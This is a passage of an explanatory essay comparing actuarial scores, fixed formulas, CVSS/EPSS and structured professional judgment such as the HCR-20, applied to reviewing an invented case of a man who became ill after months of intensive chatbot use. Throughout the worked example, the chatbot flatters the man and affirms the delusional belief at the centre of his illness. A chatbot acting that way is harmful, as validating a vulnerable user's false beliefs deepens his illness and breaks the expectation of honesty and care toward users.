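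Dawes's argument applies less well to causal contribution. Even an equal-weight score requires someone to know whether each item should raise or lower it. An earlier depressive episode could lower the chatbot's share of the blame, because the man might have fallen ill anyway, or raise it, because the chatbot's flattery did more damage to someone vulnerable. Experts could reasonably hold either view, and a formula would only hide their disagreement.

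### Building an actuarial tool

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised (VRAG-R), published in 2013, shows how developers turn recorded outcomes into an actuarial tool.

The developers began with men whose later violence they could trace, many of them from a secure psychiatric hospital in Ontario. They coded facts from each man's file and looked for those that correlated with violent reoffending. The final tool has 12 items. In *Convergent, Discriminant and Predictive Validity of Two Instruments to Assess Recidivism Risk*, Ducro and Pham report that these include marital status, alcohol or drug problems, failure on conditional release, age at the offence and a measure of antisocial behaviour. The revision dropped psychiatric diagnoses that depended on an outdated manual.

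For the original guide, the developers set each feature's weight by comparing the reoffending rate among people with that feature to the rate in the whole sample. They gave roughly one point for each five percentage points of difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the whole sample were violent again, but 55% of those who had previously failed on conditional release were. That failure would score +3. If 30% of people with some other feature were violent again, that feature would score −2. Experts decided which facts to look for in the files, but they did not have to decide how much a failed release matters.

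Some items have to be calculated separately first. For the history of non-violent crime, MacDonald explains that each past bank robbery counts seven and each indecent exposure two, so a man with one robbery and two exposures gets a history score of 7 + 2 + 2 = 11. The assessor then looks up how many points that score adds on the main scale.

The VRAG-R total can range from −32 to 40 and falls into one of nine bands. If 35 of every 100 people in a band were violent again during a set period, the assessor reports 35% for anyone in that band. *Improving Risk Communication* analysed the records of 1,238 people from the group used to set the VRAG-R's norms, and found that the relation between scores and violent reoffending was consistent over a 15-year follow-up. Developers of a similar tool for chatbot users might have to wait as long, although they could choose a shorter follow-up.

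The tool takes one to four hours to complete and requires an interview, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*. The State of Tennessee's instructions for the older version also require assessors to describe how adequate their information was, which a total alone would not show. The observed rates may not apply to new groups. Palo Alto University's *Keep out of trouble* quotes a study of a correctional sample that did not support the use of the bands.

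### Two scores for software flaws

Computer security uses both kinds of score for the same software flaws, and on a larger scale than forensic psychology can. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, manages both systems.

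CVSS is a fixed-formula score. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, an assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can strike over a network and whether a user has to click on something first. Experts chose the number that goes with each answer. Take a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a program's confidential data, without changing the data or stopping the program. The formula multiplies four numbers for ease of attack by a constant, and adds a figure for impact:

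8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

The sum is 7.482, which the rules round up to 7.5, or "High". If the assessor decides that the victim would have to click on a link, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62 and the total drops to 6.5, or "Medium". One debatable answer has changed the category, although the decimals make the score look like a measurement. Version 4, released in 2023, replaced the equation with a table, but experts still determined the order of severity in it by comparing different flaws.

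A formula guarantees the same score only when it is given the same answers, and people often disagree on those answers. Wunder and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings than before.

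Raters disagree less when using the VRAG-R, presumably because convictions and dates of birth are easier to agree on than the difficulty of a hypothetical attack. Ducro and Pham found an intraclass correlation of .85 when two psychologists trained in the tool scored the same 75 offenders. An incident score based on hospital admissions and lost jobs might be almost as reliable, but if raters also had to judge whether the chatbot had been "manipulative", their agreement would probably be closer to that seen with CVSS.

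EPSS resembles an actuarial method. Its developers train a statistical model on records of real attacks and update its estimates daily. In a comparison by FIRST using data from 2023, a policy of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have meant fixing about 57% of all flaws, and only about 4% of those fixed were exploited in the following month. Fixing flaws with an EPSS probability of at least 10% would have meant fixing fewer than 3%, and about 65% of those were exploited. However, the EPSS policy covered only 63% of the exploited flaws, compared with 82% for the CVSS policy. The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, which is meant to measure how bad an attack would be, not whether it will happen.

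A company could divide the work the same way, using a fixed formula to score how badly a user has been hurt and a trained model to estimate the chance of further harm. The model would need a very large number of cases and a reliable record of what happened next, both of which EPSS has. Network sensors can log attacks, but a former user's relapse usually appears only in a hospital file that the company can't see.

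### Scoring the invented case

A fixed formula can still score the invented case. The formula below forecasts further harm to the man himself, and severity and cause are judged separately. Following Dawes, it weights all items equally. Each item scores 0 if absent, 1 if partial or unknown, and 2 if clearly present.

| Item | Points | Basis for the points |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep during the episode | 2 | Partner's account; the reviewer decides how little sleep earns 2 |
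| Lost job | 2 | A fact that the employer can confirm |
| Earlier psychiatric episode | 1 | The reviewer's decision that depression counts for less than an earlier psychosis |
| Intensive use | 2 | Partner's account; the company could check its logs |
| Chatbot affirmed the belief | 2 | The reviewer's reading of a partial transcript |
| May return to the chatbot | 1 | Unknown, so the rule gives 1 |

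The total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 10 out of 12. If 0 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 moderate and 9 to 12 high, the case rates as high.

Only the lost job and perhaps the hours of use are plain facts. Suppose a second reviewer gives 1 for affirmation, because she thinks the chatbot was mostly playing along with what it took to be a story, and 1 for sleep, because the partner may have exaggerated. Her total is 8, which makes the case moderate. The reviewers can see exactly where they differ, which they couldn't do with two unexplained opinions, and can look for evidence about the man's sleep.

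The list omits the hospital admission because it is unclear whether it raises or lowers his risk. It suggests a severe illness that may return, but also that doctors are now treating him. The cut-offs between the bands are also arbitrary, since they aren't based on follow-up data.

### The broken leg

The best-known objection to formulas comes from Meehl himself. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate, but the equation has no item for broken legs because too few people in its data had one.

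Similarly, a chatbot user might keep his job, sleep well and score 2 on the list above, even though he has told the chatbot the date on which he plans to kill himself. Gottfredson and Moriarty (2006), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, argue on similar grounds that assessors should combine the two methods, because a person can notice an offender's demeanour or a rare event in his life that the tool does not cover.

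Meehl agreed that one should abandon the equation when the leg really is broken, but replied that real cases seldom resemble this one. A doctor can confirm a broken leg, and everyone knows how it affects an evening out without needing a theory of personality. A clinician who sets a formula aside because a patient seems hostile to his mother has much weaker grounds. Clinicians in the comparative studies could usually act on any unusual fact they noticed, so they should have beaten the formulas more often if they were good at recognising the decisive ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians see too many exceptions, so their mistaken departures from the formula outnumber the correct ones. By this standard, a stated date for a suicide would justify overriding a score, but a reviewer's feeling that a transcript is "off" would not.

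People also remember a formula's mistakes more readily than their own. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's rule because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer. He suggests that clinicians write down their predictions and check them later, so that they don't remember only their successes.

A score's designers can provide for some broken-leg cases in advance, for example with a rule that any stated plan for suicide or violence gets a response the same day, whatever the total. But they can only write rules for exceptions that somebody has thought of. Parole boards had decades of similar cases to learn from, while a new chatbot feature can cause a kind of harm that nobody had recorded when the list was written. Meehl's reply is therefore somewhat weaker for chatbots than for parole, at least until the lists are updated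 to cover new harms.

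## The case for structured professional judgment

The designers of a score can add a rule for suicide plans once they think of it, but the developers of structured professional judgment (SPJ) had a broader objection to formulas. Christopher Webster, Stephen Hart, Kevin Douglas and their colleagues wrote the HCR-20, the most widely used SPJ guide for violence. In their view, a hospital or court needs to know why someone might be violent and what would stop him, and it can't learn either from an estimate of how likely he is to be violent.

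### Preventing harm

Douglas and Kropp (2002), in *A Prevention-Based Paradigm for Violence Risk Assessment*, describe a model for preventing violence in which the assessor identifies the risk factors that matter in the case and chooses interventions based directly on them. Hart and Logan (2011), in *Formulation of Violence Risk Using Evidence-Based Assessments*, point out that developers of actuarial tools select items that separate known reoffenders from other people, even if an item plays no causal role and no treatment could change it. For example, a man's age at his first offence may predict reoffending very well, but it can't be changed by treatment.

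Hart and Logan ask what a clinician should do on learning that a patient has a 10% likelihood of violence. That could mean a 10% chance that he will kill his family with an axe within the next week or so because of a persecutory delusion, or a 10% chance that he will do something to somebody in the next ten years, perhaps without serious consequences. The example is a little unfair because actuarial tools do specify a period, but they count a shove and a murder as the same outcome if both meet their definition of violence. SPJ assessors therefore describe what kind of violence they fear and how likely, severe, imminent and frequent it might be. Similarly, a company could not tell from a 30% chance of "further harm" to a chatbot user whether to contact his family, limit his sessions or change the model.

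There is little direct evidence that SPJ prevents violence. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 206 papers and found only one that tested whether using the guide affected the amount of violence. In that study, violent incidents on a maximum-security prison wing with 47 residents fell from an average of 14 a year to 5 after staff began using the HCR-20. The study compared the same wing before and after, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, including the training staff had received. The argument that SPJ helps prevent violence therefore rests mostly on what assessors need to know, and much less on proven results.

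### Factors that matter differently in different people

Suppose two men drink heavily. One hits people only when he is drunk, and the other only when he hears voices. A formula gives both men the same points for alcohol, but treating the drinking would prevent only the first man's violence. An SPJ assessor can record that both men have a drink problem and that it is relevant to the violence of only one.

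Structured professional judgment (SPJ) helps with an item such as an earlier depressive episode, which could raise or lower the chatbot's share of the blame. An SPJ assessor can decide which applies in each case, though the decision may be wrong, whereas a formula has to treat the item the same way for every user.

### Working without outcome data

SPJ developers also don't need to follow up a large sample before they publish a guide, because they take their factors from published research. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* argues that SPJ guides should transfer better to new groups because their items aren't tuned to a single sample. Other researchers have proposed SPJ for different questions, such as the risk that a dog will bite (*The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*) and whether a defendant was criminally responsible (*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations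 Using Structured Professional Judgment*). Criminal responsibility is closer to incident review than most uses of SPJ, since the assessor judges something that has already happened.

This is a good reason to prefer SPJ to an actuarial tool for chatbot harm, but not to a fixed-formula score, which experts can also write without outcome data. An SPJ guide still needs a literature to draw on. Hart and Logan could refer to thousands of studies of risk factors for violence. Research on chatbot harm is only a few years old, so experts writing a guide would have to rely more on clinical experience.

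### The HCR-20, step by step

Version 3 of the HCR-20 (historical, clinical and risk management) came out in 2013 and has seven steps. Assessors first gather information from records, interviews and observation, then rate whether each of 20 factors is present. The *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* by Douglas, Hart and colleagues (2013) lists the factors, and the periods in the table come from *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders*.

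| Part | Period | Problems with |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The past | Violence; other antisocial behaviour; relationships; employment; substance use; major mental disorder; personality disorder; traumatic experiences; violent attitudes; response to treatment or supervision |
| Clinical | Last six months | Insight; violent ideas or intent; symptoms of major mental disorder; instability; response to treatment or supervision |
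| Risk management | Next six months | Professional services and plans; living situation; personal support; response to treatment or supervision; stress or coping |

Assessors rate each factor as absent, possibly or partly present, or present, and can omit a rating if they don't have enough information. This happens fairly often. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians left out at least one rating for 37 of 225 men in British prisons and secure hospitals. The HCR-20 leaves missing information as missing, whereas the scoring rule applied earlier to the invented case added a point for anything unknown, which raised the total. Each part of the sheet also has a line for "other considerations", where an assessor can enter something like Meehl's broken leg.

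In the third step, assessors rate each factor's relevance as low, moderate or high. A factor is relevant if the assessor thinks it helps cause this person's violence or would make the risk harder to manage. For example, a man's refusal to meet his probation officer might be highly relevant even if it causes no violence.

The fourth step is the formulation, a short explanation of why the person has been violent and might be again. Hart and Logan treat violence as a decision, even if the person makes it quickly and badly, and they sort risk factors by their effect on that decision. Motivators increase the expected rewards of violence, disinhibitors reduce its perceived drawbacks, and destabilizers impair the person's ability to monitor and control decisions. A man who robs shops might want money for drugs (a motivator), have friends who think robbery is normal (a disinhibitor) and have a psychosis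 that muddles his thinking (a destabilizer).

Assessors then write scenarios, which are brief stories about what the person could do. Hart and Logan suggest starting with a repeat of the most recent violence, then imagining a milder act, a more serious one, and a different kind of violence, such as violence against different victims. Assessors discard the implausible stories and usually keep three to five. In the sixth step, they write a management plan to prevent these scenarios, covering monitoring, treatment, supervision and the safety of possible victims.

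Assessors give summary risk ratings only at the end, when they rate the risk of future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence as low, moderate or high. They also set a date for reassessment. The developers recommend repeating the assessment at least every six to twelve months, and whenever the person's situation changes significantly.

The rating sheet labels the first summary rating "Future Violence/Case Prioritization". Hart and Logan say a moderate rating means that the case needs more effort than average to prevent violence. The rating therefore combines a forecast with a decision about resources, and an incident reviewer who wants to separate them would need a rating for each.

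Hart and Logan apply both methods to one case. For structured judgment, they use a guide for sexual violence whose steps closely resemble the HCR-20's. The case concerns a 37-year-old man convicted of attacks on two sex workers, with no earlier convictions. He scored 3 out of 12 on the STATIC-99, an actuarial tool, which put him in its "moderate-low" category. About 12% of men with that score commit another sexual offence within five years.

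The SPJ assessor wrote two competing formulations. In one, the man used force to regain a sense of mastery when he felt insecure, and alcohol and his attitudes towards women made this easier. In the other, he was acting at least partly on violent sexual fantasies. The warning sign would be trouble in a relationship under the first explanation, and a growing preoccupation with prostitutes or violent pornography under the second. The assessor therefore recommended treatment for the man's drinking and attitudes and further tests for a sexual disorder, and rated the risk as moderate. The STATIC-99 score fits both explanations equally well, so the court could not have used it to decide what treatment to order. But Hart and Logan chose this case to illustrate their own approach, and it isn't evidence of which method forecasts better.

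### Why assessors should not add up the items

In Version 2 of the HCR-20, published in 1997, assessors coded each item as 0, 1 or 2. Challinor and colleagues report that its manual warned that in clinical work "it makes little sense to sum the numbers of risk factors" and apply arbitrary cut-offs. The manual for Version 3 repeats the advice, and the rating sheet has no space for a total.

One reason to use structured judgment is that a single factor can be enough to make a patient high-risk. Suppose one patient has had minor problems in all ten historical areas but is now well. At one point per area, he scores 10 out of 40. Another patient is psychotic, has stopped his treatment and has told a nurse that he intends to attack his brother. He scores 6 if nothing else applies to him. Ranking patients by total score would put the first man ahead of the second, who needs attention more urgently.

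An HCR-20 total also has no known equivalent probability, because the guide has no official norms. Some assessors have reported a probability anyway. *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* (2022) describes a search of 546 court cases that mentioned the guide. In several, the assessor gave the court a total and a reoffending rate from an earlier study, such as 93% over seven and a half years. No defence lawyer in those cases objected to the numbers.

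Researchers add up the items too. Of the 191 studies of Version 2 that Challinor and colleagues found, 176 used scores and only 40 looked at the final judgment. None of the studies of Version 3 tested the scenarios or the management plans. This is a problem for SPJ's supporters, because much of the evidence they cite shows that the HCR-20's items work as a score. Fewer studies have tested the summary ratings, but *Performance indicators of the structured professional judgment approach for assessing risk*, a meta-analysis, found that neither SPJ nor actuarial tools were clearly more accurate.

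### A sketch of a guide for chatbot harm

The guide below is an untested illustration. The developers of a real one would need to review the literature systematically and consult clinicians.

Steenstra and Bickmore (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, began in roughly this way. They reviewed research on the risks of psychotherapy, interviewed clinical and legal experts, and compared their categories with diagnostic criteria and existing questionnaires. They propose using the taxonomy, among other things, to track a user's risk factors during a counselling conversation and detect when it becomes unsafe. This supports rating how a conversation changes as well as its worst message. But their taxonomy is for chatbots that act as therapists, so it may not suit someone who used a general chatbot to discuss his theories.

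The table's definition of intensive use comes from Morrin and colleagues' study of the Human Line Project accounts. Those accounts can't show that intensive use causes harm, because they include no unharmed users for comparison. The other definitions are invented for this example.

| Factor | Present if | Relevant if |
|---|---|---|
| User's vulnerability | The user had an earlier mental illness or a recent serious loss | The harm resembles the earlier problem, or the chatbot's replies played on it |
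| What the user sought | The user wanted comfort, treatment or agreement more than information | The chatbot supplied it in a way that kept the user coming back |
| Belief validation | The chatbot agreed with a false belief or a dangerous plan | The user acted on it, or quoted the chatbot to people who disagreed |
| Escalation over turns | Later replies went further than earlier ones on the same subject | The user's beliefs or plans grew at the same time |
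| Isolation | The user withdrew from people who might have disagreed | The chatbot took their place or encouraged the withdrawal |
| Intensity of use | Use filled most waking hours, or the user had repeated sessions that lasted eight hours or ran through the night | It displaced sleep, work or treatment |

The guide should also cover protective factors, which make further harm less likely. Kashiwagi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2018), in *Strength-based assessment for future violence risk*, tested a companion to the HCR-20 that lists 17 such factors, including coping skills, medication and a social network. Assessors rate each factor and then judge how well protected the person is overall. For a chatbot user, protective factors might include a relative who notices changes early, or a doctor who knows about the chatbot. As in the HCR-20, reviewers could omit a rating or add a factor.

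### The invented case

For the man whose partner reported nine months of intensive use, a reviewer might give these ratings:

| Factor | Presence | Relevance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Present | Moderate | He had an earlier depressive episode, but its link to this illness is unclear |
| What he sought | Omitted | Omitted | The report does not cover it |
| Belief validation | Present | High | The chatbot affirmed the belief at the centre of his illness |
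| Escalation | Omitted | Omitted | Too little of the transcript survives to compare early and late replies |
| Isolation | Possible | Moderate | He had little time for other people, but his partner stayed in touch |
| Intensity of use | Present | High | Long sessions may have cost him sleep |

The formulation might read:

> He had been depressed before and may have been vulnerable to another episode. The chatbot affirmed a belief that made him feel important, which gave him a reason to keep returning. He spent less time with people who might have doubted the belief. Long sessions cut into his sleep, and exhaustion made it harder for him to question the belief or to stop. The main alternative is that he fell ill first and the illness caused both the sleeplessness and the heavy use. In that case, the chatbot reinforced the delusion but did not start it. The company's logs might help decide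 between these explanations by showing whether his use rose before or after he stopped sleeping.

In Hart and Logan's terms, feeling important was a motivator, the lack of doubters was a disinhibitor, and the lost sleep was a destabilizer. These terms fit only loosely, because they were devised for people who decide to commit violence, and becoming deluded is not a decision. They still help the reviewer explain how the factors worked together, which a total of 10 out of 12 does not.

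The reviewer could also show the draft to the man and his partner, who may know that he stopped sleeping weeks before he first used the chatbot. *Does Risk Formulation Help Independent Review Board Decisions on Release of Prisoners?* cites a similar recommendation that assessor and prisoner should reach a shared understanding where possible.

In the most obvious scenario, he goes home, returns to the chatbot and stops sleeping again. In a milder version, his partner notices within days and calls his doctor. In a worse one, he acts on the belief and does something dangerous, such as driving after several nights awake. He could also come to a different kind of harm if he becomes depressed about losing his job and thinks of suicide. The plan might therefore include a follow-up appointment soon after discharge, an agreement with his partner about warning signs, and limits on his chatbot use if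 he accepts them. The company could test whether its current model still affirms beliefs like his.

The reviewer might rate further harm as moderate, serious physical harm as moderate and imminent harm as low, and set the next review for the day he leaves hospital. The earlier score put him in the high category. The two results differ partly because the score left out his hospital admission, which the reviewer can count both as a sign of severe illness and as a reason why little is likely to happen this week.

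### Whether the last step lets bias back in

The Hodgkin's disease study gives critics of SPJ a good argument, because the doctors' coding of individual features was useful but their overall ratings were not. SPJ assessors also code individual features carefully and then combine them in their heads. If experts go wrong mainly when they combine information, SPJ gives them no structure for the step where they need it most.

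There is some evidence of bias in HCR-20 ratings. *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* describes experiments in which 40 students gave higher historical and clinical ratings when the researchers led them to blame a person's character rather than his circumstances. In another study, trained assessors with more negative attitudes towards offenders gave higher clinical, risk management and summary ratings. An incident reviewer who thinks only foolish people believe chatbots might similarly give too much weight to the user's vulnerability and too little to what the chatbot wrote.

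SPJ's supporters can reply that much of this bias comes in before the last step. The students' bias affected their item ratings, which a formula would have added up. A formula avoids this problem only if its items are plain facts, and deciding whether a chatbot affirmed a delusion takes judgment. Hart and Logan add that assessors exercise discretion with every method, since someone has to choose the tool, score it and interpret the result.

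They also deny that an SPJ summary rating resembles the unaided opinions that Meehl studied. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003), in *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, argue that the list of factors, the definitions and the rating instructions simplify the task and guide the assessor's discretion. Assessors must consider every factor on the list, including any that don't fit their first impression, before they reach a final judgment. In a sample of 100 patients released from forensic hospitals, the final judgments improved on forecasts made from the item totals alone, which would be hard to explain if the last step only added bias. However, the study used only two raters, both specially trained, and the totals predicted violence less well than in some earlier research, so they were easier to improve on. Two of the three researchers had also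 helped to develop the HCR-20.

The result may depend on who does the reasoning. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, asked three criminologists and three chatbots to rate ten invented offenders. The criminologists gave more weight to recent improvement and the chatbots to past history. The chatbots' average rating was 3.4 out of 5, compared with the criminologists' 2.8. Because the offenders were invented, nobody can tell which group was right, and the chatbots were 2024 models that had not been given the manual. But a company that gives an SPJ guide to a language model shouldn't assume that the model will weigh the factors as its clinicians do.

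The reply to the charge of bias also depends on assessors writing down their reasoning so that others can challenge it. *An Evaluation of the Quality of HCR-20 Risk Formulations* (Hopton, Cree and colleagues, 2018) notes evidence that not all clinicians are competent at writing formulations. The review of legal cases cites a study of pre-sentence reports in which most assessors failed to record or discuss in concrete terms the risk factors, scenarios and management strategies. A company that used an SPJ guide would need to send back any file with a rating but no formulation, because the rating alone would be no easier to check than an unstructured opinion.

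## Which method forecasts harm more accurately

Structured tools forecast violence better than unstructured judgment does, though by less than their supporters often imply. Researchers have found no consistent difference in accuracy between actuarial tools and structured professional judgment (SPJ). Both findings come from studies of offenders and psychiatric patients, whom researchers usually followed through criminal records. They therefore apply to an incident reviewer's forecast of further harm, but not to judgments of severity or cause.

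### Structured tools against unstructured judgment

By 2011 the American Psychological Association was telling US courts that unstructured judgment was no longer a useful way to assess risk. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence for this view in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, examining nine earlier reviews and the 46 studies of unstructured judgment behind them. All six meta-analyses favoured structured methods, and in five the advantage was statistically significant for at least one kind of offending.

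The underlying studies were poor. Two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and Viljoen and colleagues rated 41 of the 46 as having a high risk of bias. Only 15 recorded what an assessor thought about someone's risk. Another 19 inferred it from a legal decision. If a court released a man, for example, the researchers assumed that somebody had considered him safe. But judges also consider blame and whether the jail is full. A company would make the same mistake if it assumed that every banned account had been judged likely to lead to violence.

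The comparison was also unfair to the clinicians. Researchers made all the structured ratings only for research, whereas professionals made most of the unstructured judgments in the course of their work. A clinician who thinks a patient is dangerous will try to reduce the danger, and if the treatment works, the clinician's forecast counts as an error. Several studies also favoured the formula by testing a statistical model on the same people whose records were used to build it. In one reanalysis of early research, such models had an average AUC of 0.89, which fell to 0.71 on new samples.

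Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) expected risk assessment tools to be more accurate than unstructured judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* included only studies that compared the two directly, which left 31 studies with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for risk of bias, and it did not depend on the population, the setting or how reoffending was measured. I would call the question settled for offenders, except that the result concerns total scores, so it supports adding up the items more directly than it supports an assessor's final rating in structured professional judgment (SPJ).

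Laura Guy's 2008 dissertation, *Performance indicators of the structured professional judgment approach for assessing risk*, gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. The average AUC was 0.58 for unstructured judgment, 0.67 for actuarial tools and 0.68 for SPJ tools. That means unstructured judgment would rank about 42 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, and either kind of tool about 32 or 33. The figure for unstructured judgment is shaky because it comes from only six samples.

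Nobody has established why the tools do better. Viljoen and colleagues suggest that they may direct assessors to the right facts, weigh those facts more sensibly, or stop assessors from keeping to a first impression. If most of the benefit comes from considering the right facts, an SPJ guide should provide it as well as a formula does, but if it comes from the weighting, only a formula will provide it.

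Feedback may also make human forecasts more accurate. In 2018 Dressel and Farid asked untrained people recruited online to forecast reoffending from descriptions of real defendants. They did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, but each person made 50 forecasts and learned after every one whether it was right. When Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 without feedback, the tools did significantly better than people. Incident reviewers usually close a file without learning what happened to the user. A company that arranged follow-up calls might improve its reviewers' unaided forecasts while collecting data for a score.

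### Actuarial tools against SPJ

The best evidence for actuarial tools over SPJ comes from research on sexual offending. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, combined results from 79 samples, almost all of them men whom the authorities had released from institutions or supervised in the community. They measured accuracy with d, the difference between the average scores of reoffenders and other offenders, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d converts to an AUC like this, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value:

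AUC = Φ(d / √2)

For example, a d of 0.70 gives Φ(0.495), or about 0.69. The table shows how well each method predicted new sexual offences, with AUCs converted from d using this formula.

| Method | Average d (95% confidence interval) | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial tools for sexual reoffending | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.75) | 0.69 |
| Items chosen from theory, combined by rule | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.75) | 0.68 |
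| SPJ, all studies | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.73) | 0.66 |
| SPJ, without one outlying study | 0.42 (0.25 to 0.60) | 0.62 |
| Unstructured judgment | 0.43 (0.28 to 0.58) | 0.62 |

SPJ falls between actuarial tools and unstructured judgment, as Hanson and Morton-Bourgon describe it, only if the outlying study is included. With that study, SPJ's average did not differ significantly from that of any other method. Without it, SPJ did no better than unstructured judgment and significantly worse than the actuarial tools at predicting sexual reoffending. The actuarial tools also did significantly better than unstructured judgment.

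For violent offences of any kind, SPJ did worse. Its average d was 0.31, about the same as for unstructured judgment, compared with 0.85 for actuarial tools built to predict violence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the SPJ guides in these studies covered sexual violence specifically, but actuarial tools built for sexual reoffending still reached 0.52.

The second row of the table is probably the most useful for an incident team. It covers tools whose developers chose items based on a theory of offending and combined them by rule. These tools resemble fixed-formula scores, and they ranked offenders about as well as tools whose items came from outcome data. This fits Dawes's finding that crude weights lose little accuracy. It would be rash to expect the same from a score for chatbot harm, because theories of chatbot harm lack the decades of follow-up research behind theories of sexual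 offending.

In research on violence more generally, neither approach has been clearly better. For her dissertation, Guy collected 113 reports on SPJ tools, including many unpublished ones, and compared the two approaches in 44 samples where researchers had tried an SPJ tool and an actuarial tool on the same people. Kevin Douglas and Stephen Hart, who helped to write the HCR-20, supervised the dissertation. Guy warns that her actuarial figures don't represent all research on actuarial tools, since she looked only at studies that had also tested an SPJ tool.

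Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), who had less of a stake in SPJ, reached a similar result in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, which combined 73 samples totalling 24,827 people. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, whether a tool was actuarial or SPJ did not explain its accuracy. Neither kind identified dangerous people very well. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that 41% of those whom the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk went on to offend violently.

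Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, looked at patients after they left secure hospitals. Their main analysis included only samples of more than 100 patients in which independent researchers had tested the tool. Version 2 of the HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), the actuarial tool, both had an average AUC of 0.69 for violent reoffending. The Static-99, which was built for sexual offenders, had 0.64. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 alone had 0.72. That average comes from only three studies, and the confidence intervals overlap, but it gives no sign that the clinical and risk management items improve the ranking. Those items may still be worth rating, since they are the ones a treatment plan can change. There were too few suitable studies of Version 3, the current HCR-20, to calculate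 an average.

*A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026), the latest large review, combined 15 studies of the VRAG's successor, with 3,932 participants in total. The average AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending, 0.71 for any reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. Au and colleagues compare these results with Ogonah and colleagues' average of 0.69 for Version 2 of the HCR-20, but mislabel it as Version 3. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the two current tools would perform against each other.

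Two of the 15 studies tested whether the VRAG-R could predict violence by patients who were still in hospital, and neither found that it could. Most of the tool's items describe a person's history, which hardly changes from one week to the next. An incident reviewer often needs to know whether a user is in danger this week, and a score based mainly on history may predict that poorly, even if it ranks the same users well over ten years.

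### Tests of SPJ that leave out the judgment

Researchers often test an SPJ guide by adding up its items, against the developers' instructions. Guy found 110 usable results for total scores and only 32 for summary risk ratings. Sometimes researchers have no alternative. *Predicting Reoffending Using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)* followed young male offenders in Hunan, China, for five years, but their files contained no summary ratings because forensic psychiatrists there did not use SPJ tools to make them. The study could therefore test whether the SAVRY's items predicted reoffending, but not whether summary ratings did.

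Reviews also classify these totals differently. If a researcher added up the items of the SVR-20, an SPJ guide for sexual violence, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon would count the total as a kind of actuarial measure because a rule produced it, while Guy would count it as a result for SPJ because the items came from an SPJ guide. The same good result would therefore support formulas in one review and expert judgment in the other. In *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, Skeem and Monahan (2011) argue that the available tools differ by degrees in how much of the process they fix by rule, so a simple division between clinical and actuarial methods no longer describes them. I think this is right, and a conclusion such as "SPJ equals actuarial" may therefore be based on comparing one kind of sum with another.

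SPJ still does reasonably well when judged by its summary risk ratings alone. Guy's average AUC for these ratings was 0.69, compared with 0.68 for totals. For physical violence, including sexual violence, the ratings reached 0.77 and the totals 0.68. But only nine samples contributed ratings for that outcome, against 40 for totals, and most of those 40 were different from the nine. The assessors who recorded a rating may simply have had better training or fuller files.

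A better test is to have the same assessors produce both a total and a judgment for the same people. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found five studies of sexual offenders that did this. The average d was 0.93 for judgments and 0.82 for totals, or AUCs of about 0.74 and 0.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judgments did better in three studies and totals did better in two. Both studies that favoured totals were master's theses in which students with little assessment experience made the judgments.

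Accuracy varied far more between the five studies than between the two methods. In one study, d was 1.35 for judgments and 1.19 for totals, and in another it was 0.14 and 0.31. Where the judgments were accurate, the totals generally were too, which suggests that the quality of the files, the skill of the raters and the choice of offenders mattered more than how the ratings were combined. These results weaken the critics' claim that an expert's last step must spoil the earlier ones. They weaken the case for SPJ nearly as much, because the extra reasoning improved the forecast only slightly, if at all.

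### Authors who test their own tools

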